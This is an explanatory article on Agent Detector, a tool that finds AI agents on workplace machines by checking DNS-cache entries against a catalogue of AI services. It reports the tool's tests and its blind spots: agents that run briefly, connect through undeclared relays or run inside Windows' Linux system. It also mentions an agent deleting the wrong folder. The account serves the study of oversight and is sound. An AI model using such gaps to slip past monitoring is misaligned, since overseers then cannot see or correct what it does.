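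Agents are hard to detect because they behave much like ordinary software. A program that installs software packages, for example, also keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis call an ordinary program that behaves like an agent its behavioural twin. Agent Detector tells the two apart by checking which service the program connects to. It often gets the service's name from the DNS cache, a temporary list of the internet addresses a computer has recently looked up, and compares it with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services.

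The researchers tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, running each five times on one workstation. Two simpler methods that looked only at behaviour wrongly flagged every behavioural twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found each of the 12 agents in most of the runs. Finding all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 78%, and the researchers had written the agents themselves. They say the test is too small to rank detectors.

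The detector's main weakness is timing. The names of some services stay in the cache for only one to five minutes, and about a third of scans caught an agent that worked on and off. If scans were independent, eight in a working day would have a 96% chance of catching such an agent (1 − (2/3)⁸). If an agent runs for three minutes once a day and leaves no other trace, hourly scans have a 5% chance of catching it each day, or 64% over 20 working days. The detector also misses agents that connect through an undeclared relay or run inside Windows' built-in Linux system.

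The detector can show an employer that a laptop runs OpenClaw, but not that OpenClaw deleted the wrong folder. Its notice to the user could link to a fault-reporting form, which she could use as soon as she learns that her employer already knows about the agent.

Critics say monitoring drives use further out of sight. In UpGuard's survey, 45% of workers found ways around blocked applications, and TechRadar cites a Software AG survey in which 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after a ban. Canale and Soulis cite a modelling study in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as doing little. These findings concern blocking, so a notice that blocks nothing should provoke less evasion. But a worker who sees one may reasonably suspect that a warning will follow, and she can continue on her own phone.

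An employer can check whether a detector is causing staff to hide unapproved AI use by surveying them anonymously before installing it and again a few months later. Suppose the detector's count of unapproved agents falls by 80%, but the share of staff who admit to using one falls only from 20% to 16%. Most of the use has then probably moved to where the employer can't see it or its failures.
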